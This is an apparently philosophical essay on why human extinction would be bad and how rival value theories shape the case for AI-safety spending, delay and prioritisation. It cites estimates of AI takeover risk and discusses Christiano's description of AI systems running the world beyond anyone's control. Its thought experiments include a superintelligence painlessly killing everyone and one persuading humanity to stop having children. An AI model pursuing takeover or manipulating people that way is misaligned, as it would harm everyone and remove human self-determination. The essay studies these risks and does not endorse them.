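# Why human extinction would be bad, and what the case for AI safety needs from the answer

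## What the argument claims, and where it relies on a judgement of value

The argument that artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential risk starts from the fact that AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task. Nobody yet knows how to control such a system, as the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton conceded in a Toronto lecture that Field reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). If the system pursued goals that conflict with human ones, it might kill everyone or take permanent control of the world. People should therefore act now to make this less likely.

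Most of the public dispute is about facts: how soon such systems will arrive, what they will try to do, and whether engineers can control them. The argument also relies on the value judgement that it would be bad if everyone died, which gets less attention because it seems too obvious to need defending. But people who agree with it give very different reasons, and those reasons determine how much money, time and benefit it is worth giving up to lower the risk.

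Laid out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Advanced AI may kill everyone, or permanently disempower humanity.
2. Either outcome would be very bad.
3. People can lower the risk, and the badness of the outcome justifies what this would cost.

The conclusion is that people ought to pay the cost.

The AI safety researchers Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) give the bluntest current version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: if any group builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques, everyone on Earth will die. Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026. That November, he covered all three premises in his opening remarks at a lecture series in Toronto, which Wells (2026) quotes in *Driverless*. Christiano said that there is a high risk of an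 AI takeover within three years, that this would be a terrible situation, and that people should be working "incredibly hard" to avoid it. By a takeover he meant that AI systems with goals of their own would run the world as humans run it now, and that nobody, not even the American president, could stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, and said that even if nobody did, a takeover would end human self-determination.

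Philosophers use the term "existential catastrophe" for an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or through a permanent loss short of it. Existential risk is the risk of such an event. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom excluded disasters from which humanity could recover, such as a world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, though either would be horrible. The details of the definition remain in dispute. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys rival definitions, including some based on lost potential and others based on lost expected value (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability).

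Losing humanity's potential is bad only to the extent that humanity would have done something good with it. The second premise is therefore not true by definition, though talk of lost potential can make it look that way.

### Why no estimate of probability settles the matter

Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10%, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). Christiano thinks the risk over three years is roughly 50% if development continues as fast as possible. Even if both estimates are right, they don't by themselves establish what anyone should do.

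To see why, take the argument in its simplest quantitative form. Let D stand for how bad the catastrophe would be, r for the amount by which some measure lowers its probability, and C for what the measure costs, in the same units as D. The measure is worth taking if

r × D > C

A programme that cut the risk from 10% to 9% would have an r of 0.01, so it would be worth a hundredth of whatever it is worth to avoid the catastrophe for certain. Forecasters and engineers can try to estimate r. No amount of forecasting will supply D. If D were zero, it would be pointless to spend a penny on the problem even if the risk stood at 99%. (Some people object to multiplying small probabilities by large stakes, and others think that killing everyone would be wrong whatever the sums come to. They still need a premise about what is bad or wrong, and a forecast won't give them one either.)

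Finneron-Burns observes in *'Humanity'* that many philosophers take it for granted that extinction would be bad or wrong and go straight to ways of avoiding it. But a few prominent people in AI question this assumption. Richard Sutton, who pioneered reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems through rewards, once invited an audience to imagine that AI systems take over and kill us all, and then asked, "is it so bad?" Other species came before humans, he said, and it is arrogant to think that the human form should last for ever. Sutton grants the whole factual scenario for the sake of argument, so the remaining disagreement is about whether extinction would be bad.

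In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reproduce Sutton's remarks and treat the topic as peripheral to their case. They point out that most people don't want a rogue superintelligence to kill them, their families or their friends. They themselves care about both people now alive and the long-term future, including the future of non-human minds. They see no tension between the two because, in their view, backing off from superintelligence serves both.

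Given their view of the facts, this is reasonable. If not backing off would almost certainly kill everyone, then r is close to one, and almost any substantial value of D will justify a very large sacrifice. But few people are as sure as they are. The less a measure would lower the risk, the more the case for it depends on D.

### Spending more, delaying AI, and putting this risk first

Mogensen (2023) notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that how much weight extinction risk deserves against other priorities may depend on how good it would be for humanity to survive. How good survival would be also determines which of at least three conclusions the argument can reach, and these differ greatly in strength.

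The mildest conclusion is that governments and companies should put much more money and skilled people's time into AI safety. This needs only a modest value premise, since governments already pay to prevent premature deaths, and a disaster that killed everybody would cause more of them than any other. Someone can accept this conclusion without having any opinion about future generations.

A bolder conclusion is that the world should delay advanced AI. Christiano argues that AI companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets, as Patel reports in *Paul Christiano* (2026). Yudkowsky and Soares want developers to back off for the foreseeable future. But advanced AI might cure diseases and make people much richer, and some of those it would have saved will die during the delay. To justify the delay, the catastrophe must be bad enough, after allowing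 for the odds, to outweigh what people now alive would lose by waiting. If only living people count, delay could save some lives and lose others, so the answer depends on the exact size of the risk and the length of the delay. Someone who also counts the loss of every later generation can accept a long delay in return for a small reduction in the risk.

The boldest conclusion is that this risk should come before all other causes. That is true only if an hour or a dollar spent on preventing an AI catastrophe does more good than it would if spent on fighting malaria, preventing wars or relieving animal suffering. People who believe this usually believe that losing the future would be far worse than any harm in the present.

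The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of this way of thinking, argues in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025) that it implies health professionals should give less priority to treatments that do nothing for humanity's long-term survival, wherever they could use the resources to protect it. This holds even if the probability of any given extinction scenario is tiny. Torres cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who accepts the view and draws the uncomfortable conclusion that, other things being equal, it is more important to save lives in rich countries than in poor ones, because people in rich countries are better placed to protect the long-term future.

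Someone could place a very high value on the future and still not put preventing extinction first. *Better Futures*, from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates this with a calculation. Suppose that there is a 20% chance that humanity fails to survive, and that if it does survive, the future will be only a tenth as good as it could be. Removing the whole risk would then add 2% of the value of the best feasible future (0.2 × 0.1). Leaving the risk where it is and making every future in which humanity survives as good as possible would add 72% (0.8 × 0.9). These rough numbers show how much is at stake in each problem, but they don't take into account how hard either problem is to solve.

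### Parfit's three outcomes

Much of the modern debate about how bad extinction would be goes back to the last pages of a book by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares three outcomes:

- peace;
- a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's existing population;
- a nuclear war that kills 100%.

Parfit compared three outcomes, each worse than the one before: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would say the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%, which accounts for nearly all the deaths. He believed that the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone is "very much greater".

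Parfit's reason is that nearly all of civilised history may still lie ahead, since civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. That future is still possible if the survivors of the smaller war rebuild, as the comparison assumes, but it is lost if nobody survives. Parfit compares this possible history to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed. Five thousand years out of a billion is equivalent to about 0.43 seconds of a day.

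Parfit expected two groups to agree with him for different reasons. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would object to the loss of all the happiness that could have followed. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just world community. For them, extinction would be bad because it would prevent the highest achievements of these kinds, which would have come in later centuries. Parfit had particular hopes for non-religious ethics, which he thought many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

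Both groups are betting that the future would be good on balance. When Parfit returned to this in 2011, he was more tentative, writing that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good". Mogensen remarks that this is much weaker than saying they will.

The comparison also matters for AI takeovers that kill nobody. If extinction is so bad because the future is lost, then a takeover that left eight billion people alive but permanently powerless could be nearly as bad, since it could prevent much of the same future. Someone who thinks extinction is so bad because of the deaths would judge such a takeover far less severely, though the survivors could still have many grounds for complaint.

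Torres names the two things that Parfit's comparison separates. Going extinct is the process by which humanity ends, with whatever deaths and suffering it involves. Being extinct is the lasting state in which no humans exist, however one defines "human". Torres sorts views on extinction into three families. On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the harms of going extinct. On a further-loss view, such as Parfit's, being extinct is a loss in addition to those harms. Pro-extinctionists think that being extinct would be better than carrying on, though most of them agree that killing people to get there would be terrible. In a disaster whose death toll climbs steadily towards the whole population, things get worse with each death. Equivalence theorists think that the badness levels off when the last person dies, further-loss theorists think that it rises sharply at that point,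 and pro-extinctionists think that things then start to improve.

### Where a value comes from, and whether it must be a value for someone

Someone can see human extinction as a loss without having a religious reason, because whether it would be a loss is a separate question from whether anyone would be left to suffer it.

Religious thinkers trace the value of human life to God or to a sacred order, while secular thinkers look for its source elsewhere. People also disagree about whether something can be bad without being bad for anybody. According to a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Opponents of that view believe in impersonal value, meaning that an outcome can be better or worse without being better or worse for any particular person.

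Either answer to one question is compatible with either answer to the other, so there are four kinds of reason to regret the end of humanity. Here is an example of each:

| | Person-affecting | Impersonal |
|---|---|---|
| **Religious** | A sudden end would rob living people of the time to repent and be saved. | Creation would lack a kind of creature that God meant it to contain. |
| **Secular** | Everyone alive would lose the years they had left. | Happiness, art and science would stop for good. |

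The religious and impersonal reason has a long history. For many centuries most people in the West believed in a Great Chain of Being, in which every kind of creature has its place and the completeness of the whole reflects God's perfection. Torres explains that they concluded no kind of creature could ever go extinct. Such a loss would have been a flaw in creation itself, whether or not any creature was worse off.

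Christiano gave his Toronto audience a secular, person-affecting reason. He told them that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, as Gibbs reported in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (2026). His remark was about the deaths of people in the audience and does not depend on the unborn.

The secular, impersonal reasons are those given by Parfit's two groups. Parfit argued that secular ethics needs reasons of this kind. Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore which people come to exist. Suppose a government chooses a risky form of nuclear energy, and centuries later an accident kills thousands of people who would never have existed under a safer policy. If their lives were worth living up to then, the choice was not worse for them, but there is surely something wrong with it. Parfit inferred that the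 objection must appeal to the quality and quantity of lives lived, rather than to what is good or bad for the particular people affected. He admitted that he had not found a satisfactory principle of this sort, and the ones he examined had consequences he could not accept.

Of the four kinds of reason, the secular, person-affecting one has by far the widest support. Religious believers can accept it alongside their own reasons. People who think the loss of the future would be much worse can accept it too, as can most of those who would like humanity to die out peacefully.

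## The view that the deaths of people now alive are reason enough

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would cut short more than eight billion lives, and many people think that alone is enough to make the case for AI safety. On this view, governments can justify spending on AI safety the same way they justify spending on road safety, without appealing to concern for people in the distant future.

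In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley work this out in dollars. Their chapter appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection about the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. They set that view aside and ask how much the United States government should spend on preventing global catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

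### An American's risk of dying in a catastrophe

The estimates come mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord. In 2020 Ord put the chance over the next hundred years at 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Simply adding these up would give 18%, but each figure assumes that no other disaster has destroyed humanity's potential first. The chance of getting through the century without any of them is therefore

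0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83

and the chance of at least one is about 17%. If the risk is the same in every decade, it comes to about 1.85% per decade, because a 98.15% chance of escape, ten times over, is 83%.

If everyone faces the same danger, a catastrophe that kills at least five billion out of fewer than nine billion people has at least a 5/9 chance of killing any one person. With a 1.85% chance of such a catastrophe over the next decade, each American has a 1.03% chance of dying in one (1.85% × 5/9). Some Americans will die of other causes first, which lowers the average to about 1%. This is roughly ten times their risk of dying in a car accident.

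The calculation probably overstates the danger from AI, even if Ord's figures are right. His 10% covers every kind of existential catastrophe from AI, including a takeover that leaves most people alive, but Shulman and Thornley treat it all as the chance of a disaster that kills at least five billion people. On the other hand, they leave out engineered pandemics that kill billions without destroying humanity's potential.

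Their inputs are also old. Ord's date from 2020, and the AI estimates they set beside Ord's date from 2021 and 2022. Here are some later ones:

| Risk | Ord, 2020 (next hundred years) | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 10%, existential catastrophe | 5% or 10%, median of AI researchers in 2023, for extinction or similar disempowerment; roughly 50%, Christiano in 2026, for a takeover within three years if development continues as fast as possible |
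| **Engineered pandemic** | 3%, existential catastrophe | 7.6%, forecasters in 2025, for an engineered pathogen that cuts the world's population by a tenth or more by 2100 |
| **Nuclear war** | 5%, full-scale war | 11%, forecasters in 2025, for a thermonuclear war before 2070 |

The forecasters belong to Metaculus, an online forecasting community. Few of these figures measure the same thing, so they don't show how much the risk has changed. Ord (2024), in *The Precipice revisited*, judged that the risk of nuclear war had gone up since Russia invaded Ukraine. The picture for pandemics was mixed, since Covid-19 had exposed weak institutions but also sped up vaccine development.

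The estimates for AI are the most disputed. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the researchers' estimates as a sign that the problem deserves attention, while Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the wording of the questions inflated them. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in work on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100. That is high, but people tend to go into this work because they already think the risk is high.

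If Ord's 10% is spread evenly over ten decades, only about 1% falls in the present one. That is far too low if Christiano is even roughly right.

### What it is worth paying to lower the risk

The rest of the calculation depends on how much the spending would lower the risk, and doesn't use the 17% directly. Governments have to make the same kind of estimate for more familiar dangers when they set their budgets.

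Economists put a price on such reductions with the value of a statistical life. Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average, so the value of a statistical life for this group is $7 million. The US Department of Transportation used a main figure of $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

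Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year package that includes prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points (0.1 × 5/9).
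2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years, because the benefit comes later than the cost, leaves $646 billion.

So the package's benefit exceeds its cost, even though Shulman and Thornley chose the lowest official value of a life and the highest official discount rate. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive in 2025. With the main value of a life, a 3% discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, the benefit is over twenty times the cost.

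The weak point is the estimate of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but it is still a guess. On the cautious assumptions, the package doesn't pay for itself if the true figure is below about 0.06 percentage points.

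AI also accounts for very little of the money. Of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, at most $10 billion goes to AI safety and governance, and nearly all the rest goes to protection against pandemics. The analysis therefore doesn't show how much good the AI spending would do by itself. But at the same cautious prices, $10 billion would be worth spending if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by as little as about 1 in 65,000.

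Jones, an economist at Stanford, considers AI separately and arrives at much larger sums. If a life is worth $10 million, then removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. In Jones's model, people who care only about themselves divide their income for ten years between consumption and lowering a one-off risk of extinction. In the main version the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. These people would do best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

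Since nobody knows the right values, Jones ran the model ten million times with different ones. The amount worth spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. In about two thirds of the runs it was at least 1%, which Gilson (2026) puts at more than $310 billion a year for the United States. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

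In a third of the runs, however, the best amount to spend was nothing, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Jones has no evidence about how well money reduces AI risk, and so uses a wide range of values. If living people's lives are worth what American agencies assume, the stakes are high enough to justify enormous spending, and the remaining doubt is whether it would work.

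Neither calculation settles whether the world should delay AI. Nick Bostrom modelled that trade-off for living people in 2026.

### The charge that the longtermist argument overshoots

Shulman and Thornley also leave future generations out because they think the best-known longtermist argument proves too much, or "overshoots". According to that argument, the future could contain an enormous number of people, their lives will probably be good, and it is better if there are more good lives. Losing the future would then be an overwhelming loss, and people now alive should accept extreme sacrifices to make that loss even slightly less likely.

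Shulman and Thornley describe what a government might do if it took the argument literally. It could pay researchers large salaries not to work on any technology that carried even a very small existential risk. It could build isolated colonies deep underground, whose residents would train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. Voters would soon vote such a government out, so they conclude that no democracy can base its policy on the argument.

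They also think that the extra sacrifice would achieve little, because many safety measures reduce the same risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is then 1%. Safer research that halves the chance of an outbreak would lower the risk by half a percentage point, to 0.5%. Adding a detection system that halves the chance of an outbreak becoming a catastrophe would lower it by only another quarter of a point, to 0.25%. The cheapest and most effective measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, so the expensive ones that fail it would have less risk left to remove.

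Counting only deaths changes some priorities. Ord estimates a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war this century, but only about a 0.1% chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's long-term potential. Nuclear war is therefore a more urgent problem for someone who wants to save living people than for someone who mainly wants to save the future. Refuges for a few thousand survivors, by contrast, would protect the future but hardly anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them out of concern for others. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, that would be $1.65 billion a year.

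Ord replied that someone can believe people matter equally whenever they live without believing that the present generation must make vast sacrifices. Many people believe that foreigners matter as much as their neighbours, but they don't conclude that a state may force unlimited sacrifices on its citizens for the sake of foreigners. Longtermists can limit what a government may demand in the same way, and they can also take into account what voters will accept. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed that the world should spend more on protecting its future than it spends on ice cream, and perhaps 1% of its income in the longer term.

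The critics replied by narrowing their charge to the argument from the enormous number of future lives. They accepted that other longtermist arguments don't overshoot, but complained that these give governments no way to decide how much risk reduction a billion dollars ought to buy. This seems right but incomplete. A limit on what the state may force on people stops the argument from overshooting in politics. The limit is less help to private donors choosing between AI safety and malaria, because they aren't forcing anything on anyone.

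### Whose objections count

Shulman and Thornley leave future people out to show that a government has reason enough to prevent extinction without counting them. Contractualists have a principled reason to leave them out. According to T. M. Scanlon, the philosopher who developed contractualism, an act is wrong if any principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person objects individually and only on their own behalf, so a loss of happiness in the world overall does not count as an objection.

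Finneron-Burns, in *What’s wrong with human extinction?* (2017), applies this test to four possible objections to extinction:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would put an end to rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause living people pain or death.
- It would cause them psychological trauma.

Finneron-Burns accepts only the objections about pain, death and trauma, because these are about what extinction would do to someone. Nobody can object to not being born, because people who never exist can't be worse off for missing out on life.

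The theory allows only objections based on how a principle would affect a person. The end of civilisation might be a great loss, but it is an impersonal one, so the theory does not count it. A composer could object that nobody would be left to hear her music, but that objection is about her own life and what gives it a point, so it would come under trauma.

For contractualists, a person who is about to lose forty years of life has about as strong an objection as anyone can have. Anyone on Earth could object to a principle that let a company build superintelligence for profit when it knew the result might kill everyone. But someone dying of a disease that AI might cure could object to a ban. Contractualists would have to decide which objection was stronger, and the number of unborn people wouldn't affect their decision.

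On this theory, extinction wouldn't be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effects on living people. In *What we owe to future people*, Finneron-Burns (2024) bases a whole account of duties between generations on the same theory.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) argue that Finneron-Burns and the philosopher Johann Frick assume too readily that people who might exist but never will can't lose out by not existing. If such people can lose out, each of them has an objection too. Contractualists don't add objections together, so the strength of each objection would still matter more than the number of people who had one.

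### Extinction as the worst of ordinary disasters

Unlike contractualism, which is about what is wrong, Torres's equivalence view is about what is bad. Equivalence theorists count only the harms of going extinct. They think extinction raises no moral problem of its own, so we can explain what is bad about it in the same terms as a famine or a war. On their view, a disaster that ends humanity is the worst possible one because no other could kill so many people.

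Torres, who holds this view with some qualifications, thinks it gives very strong reasons to prevent extinction, and that people underestimate those reasons because they can't take in large numbers. One more death feels like a large difference when the number of murders rises from three to four, but like nothing when the number of deaths in a war rises from 1,984,723 to 1,984,724.

Torres also argues that extinction would cause a kind of suffering that other disasters don't, if people knew it was happening. In hard times people comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world, which they couldn't truthfully say during an extinction. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), a plague leaves the narrator, Lionel Verney, alone on Earth and desperately lonely. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks it is wrong to have children, concedes that the last generation might be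 so miserable that it could be right to create a few more people to make the decline gentler. Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people value would no longer matter to them if they knew that nobody would come after them.

The evidence for this extra suffering comes from novels and thought experiments, since nobody has lived through the end of humanity. The suffering would also take time to develop. People who had known for years that they were the last would suffer a great deal from it, but an AI system that killed everyone within an hour would cause very little. Where it did arise, it would make killing everyone somewhat worse than killing 99% of people, even to someone who gives no weight to the future, but the difference would be much smaller than the one Parfit saw.

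### Dying out without suffering

If extinction is bad only because it harms people now alive, an extinction that did them no harm should not be bad. Torres considers a superintelligence that kills everyone in the same instant, painlessly and without warning. Nobody would be afraid beforehand or left to grieve, so the only possible harm is death itself.

The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death doesn't harm the person who dies. As long as we exist, our death hasn't happened, and once it has happened, we no longer exist to be harmed. An equivalence theorist who accepts this has to say that the sudden death of everyone on Earth wouldn't be bad.

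Most people who reject that conclusion hold some version of the deprivation account, which Thomas Nagel defended in his 1970 essay "Death". They think death is bad for people because it deprives them of the good things a longer life would have given them. A woman who dies in her sleep at twenty may lose sixty years, and this is bad for her even though she never finds out. If the average person has forty years left, the instant death of eight billion people would deprive them of about 320 billion years of life in total.

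Epicureans can ask when the woman suffers this harm. Defenders of the deprivation account can answer that they are comparing two whole lives, and that the longer one would have been better for her. They don't need to find a moment at which she is badly off. They also don't have to say that the unborn suffer the same loss, since she existed and had a life that could have gone on.

An Epicurean who judges only by harm would have to accept the strange conclusion that an AI system painlessly killing everyone is less bad than someone painlessly killing one person, because only the single death leaves family and friends to grieve. Epicurus's view also fits badly with the cost-benefit analysis, which depends on what people will pay to avoid dying, even when the death would be quick. Basing the case for AI safety on the deaths of living people therefore requires the deprivation account or something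 like it.

Suppose instead that nobody dies early, but everyone freely decides not to have children and humanity dies out over about 120 years. In one version Torres describes, a superintelligence persuades people to do this with good arguments. Equivalence theorists see nothing bad in this extinction if nobody suffers. Finneron-Burns's contractualism has the same result, because no living person bears a burden they haven't chosen. Jan Narveson, a utilitarian with a person-affecting view, also concluded that people have no duty to keep humanity going. Sidgwick disagreed. He saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

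It is hard to imagine this happening without harm. The last people would grow old with nobody younger to feed or nurse them, and some might regret their decision when it was too late. If a few people wanted children but gave in to pressure, their childlessness wouldn't be voluntary. And if an AI system had talked eight billion people into the same choice, there would be reason to doubt how freely any of them had made it.

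Equivalence theorists can count all of this against such an ending. To test their view properly, we have to suppose that machines look after the old, nobody has regrets, and the last person dies peacefully at a great age. Anyone who still thinks this would be a terrible loss must believe that extinction is bad for some reason besides suffering and early death.

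## The view that the lives of future people make extinction far worse

Many of those who would regret even a painless, voluntary end to humanity are thinking of the people who would otherwise have lived. Sidgwick was one of them. He called a universal refusal to have children the greatest of conceivable crimes "from a Utilitarian point of view", which he set out in *The Methods of Ethics* (seventh edition, 1907; first published in 1874).

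Sidgwick judged outcomes by total happiness. He thought a population should keep growing even if the average person becomes less happy, as long as the happiness of the extra people outweighs what everyone else loses. On this view, ten billion people with a happiness of 6 each (60 billion in total) would be better than eight billion with 7 each (56 billion). One person's celibacy hardly affects the total while others are having children, but if everyone were celibate, humanity would die out and the centuries after that would add no happiness.

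John Q (2026), in *Utilitarianism*, thinks this is where utilitarianism went wrong. He argues that it began as a philosophy for public policy and Sidgwick turned it into a theory of what is objectively right in any circumstances. Philosophers also disagree about whether adding happy people makes the world better. If it does, and humanity could have an enormous number of descendants with good lives, even a small reduction in extinction risk does a great deal of expected good.

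The threat of nuclear war made this argument urgent in the early 1980s. In *The Fate of the Earth*, Jonathan Schell (1982) imagined a substance that sterilised everyone but did no other harm. Nobody would die early, but the species would die out. Schell called extinction a "second death", distinct from the deaths of everyone on Earth.

### Sagan's 500 trillion people

In *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) warned that smoke from burning cities could cool the planet enough to threaten the whole species, and he estimated the size of the loss from extinction. He thought that nearly everyone who would lose their chance to live would be a future person. People who thought killing everyone would be only about ten times worse than killing several hundred million had, in his view, left these future people out.

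He assumed that the population stays the same size, that people live for about 100 years, and that humanity lasts ten million years, which he took to be typical of a successful species. Ten million years is 100,000 lifetimes of 100 years. With about five billion people alive at a time, that makes

100,000 × 5 billion = 500 trillion future people

That is a million times the death toll of a war that killed 500 million people. Sagan added other measures of the loss, including culture, science and what our ancestors contributed to their descendants' future.

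If a measure lowers the chance of losing this whole future by one in a million, it will almost certainly save nobody, but it has a one-in-a-million chance of saving 500 trillion people. In expectation, it saves 500 million lives. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the same cut in risk saves 8,000 lives in expectation.

Sagan's assumptions are rough, but only a very large error would change the conclusion. If birth rates stay low and the population shrinks to a tenth of its 1983 size, the measure still saves 50 million lives in expectation. The most important assumption is that humanity will last millions of years if it survives the present danger.

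### Why Bostrom put safety before speed

Sagan considered only people living on Earth. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

The number is far larger if computers can host conscious minds. Bostrom estimated that the energy of one star could power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. One star could then support 10²⁵ minds at once, and each second of delay would mean about 10²⁹ fewer lives.

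Bostrom concluded from this that utilitarians should simply try to minimise existential risk, rather than develop technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity has a billion years in which to use the stars, it would lose one part in 100 million of that time by starting ten years late, and all of it by going extinct. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of up to ten million years, or 1% of that time.

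Someone with a person-affecting view would have to balance safety against speed, because living people may die before new technology can save them. But Bostrom thought that many people who aren't utilitarians should agree with him. They might value friendship, beauty or noble character rather than happiness, but extinction would still be an enormous loss by their standards if they think that more of these things is better and that it doesn't matter much when they occur.

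Bostrom's calculation would justify a ten-year pause in AI development that lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than 1 in 100 million. That threshold is too low, because the calculation leaves out whatever else might destroy humanity during the pause.

### Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) develop this reasoning into a general view about priorities. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, meaning everything after about 100 years from now. They defend one version about which options are best and another about what people ought to do. The first version is that, in the most important decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.

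"The Case for Strong Longtermism" compares ways of reducing existential risk with a charity that hands out bed nets to prevent malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The benefit of reducing existential risk depends on how many people there will be. If people stay on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives a century, there will be 10¹⁴ lives. If they settle the Milky Way, there could be 10³⁶, or 10⁴⁵ if digital minds count.

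The largest possibilities dominate any average of these numbers. Even a 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the average. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, but they repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ for readers who don't want to rely on such speculative futures. Sagan's estimate is five times the lowest of these.

For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of these catastrophes. The billion dollars then lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points (0.1% × 1%), and each $100 lowers it by one in a trillion. Here are the lives that each $100 would save in expectation:

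| Expected number of future beings | Asteroid detection | Pandemic prevention | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10²⁴** | 300,000 | 200 million | 1 trillion |
| **10¹⁸** | 0.3 | 200 | 1 million |
| **10¹⁴** | 0.00003 | 0.02 | 100 |

On the lowest estimate, only AI safety does better than bed nets, and it has the weakest evidence of the items compared. NASA has counted asteroids, but Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard numbers on how well AI safety work succeeds. Still, their estimate of 100 lives saved is 4,000 times the figure for bed nets, which leaves a wide margin for error. To reverse the result, they have to assume both that the risk from AI is only 0.001% and that a billion dollars removes only 0.001% of it, a combination they consider unreasonable.

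AI also supports their case in another way. If an AI system, or a dictator using one, took over, there might still be a huge population in the far future, much of it made up of conscious machines. Preventing a bad takeover would make those lives go better, which is good even if adding happy people to the world is not.

A common objection is that nobody can predict the far future. Greaves and MacAskill mention that longtermists in the Middle Ages might have tried to help posterity by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force. They reply that we only have to judge what is best on present evidence, and that work on AI safety is more likely to make AI safer than more dangerous. The second claim seems plausible for most technical research but less so for some policies, such as a badly designed pause, which could let less careful developers take the lead.

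Greaves and MacAskill also assume that a benefit matters equally whenever it happens. If people discounted future wellbeing by 1% a year just because it is in the future, an endless future at today's level of wellbeing would count only about as much as 100 undiscounted years at that level. Most moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting. Greaves and MacAskill also admit that their case may depend on letting tiny probabilities of enormous benefits guide decisions, which many people think is a mistake.

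Even if all of this is right, strong longtermism may change fewer decisions than its name suggests. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case for it concerns a few risks and a few choices, at today's levels of spending. That case could show that the next billion dollars should go to AI safety without showing that the next trillion should.

### Thorstad's objection

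The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that adding good lives makes the world better. He objects that people who think extinction is likely are not justified in expecting such a long future. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he starts from a simple model in which each century of human existence has value v and carries the same extinction risk r, and nothing after extinction has value.

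Humanity gets the value of this century if it survives the century, the value of the next if it survives both, and so on. The expected value of the whole future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999 centuries. At 20%, it is worth only four.

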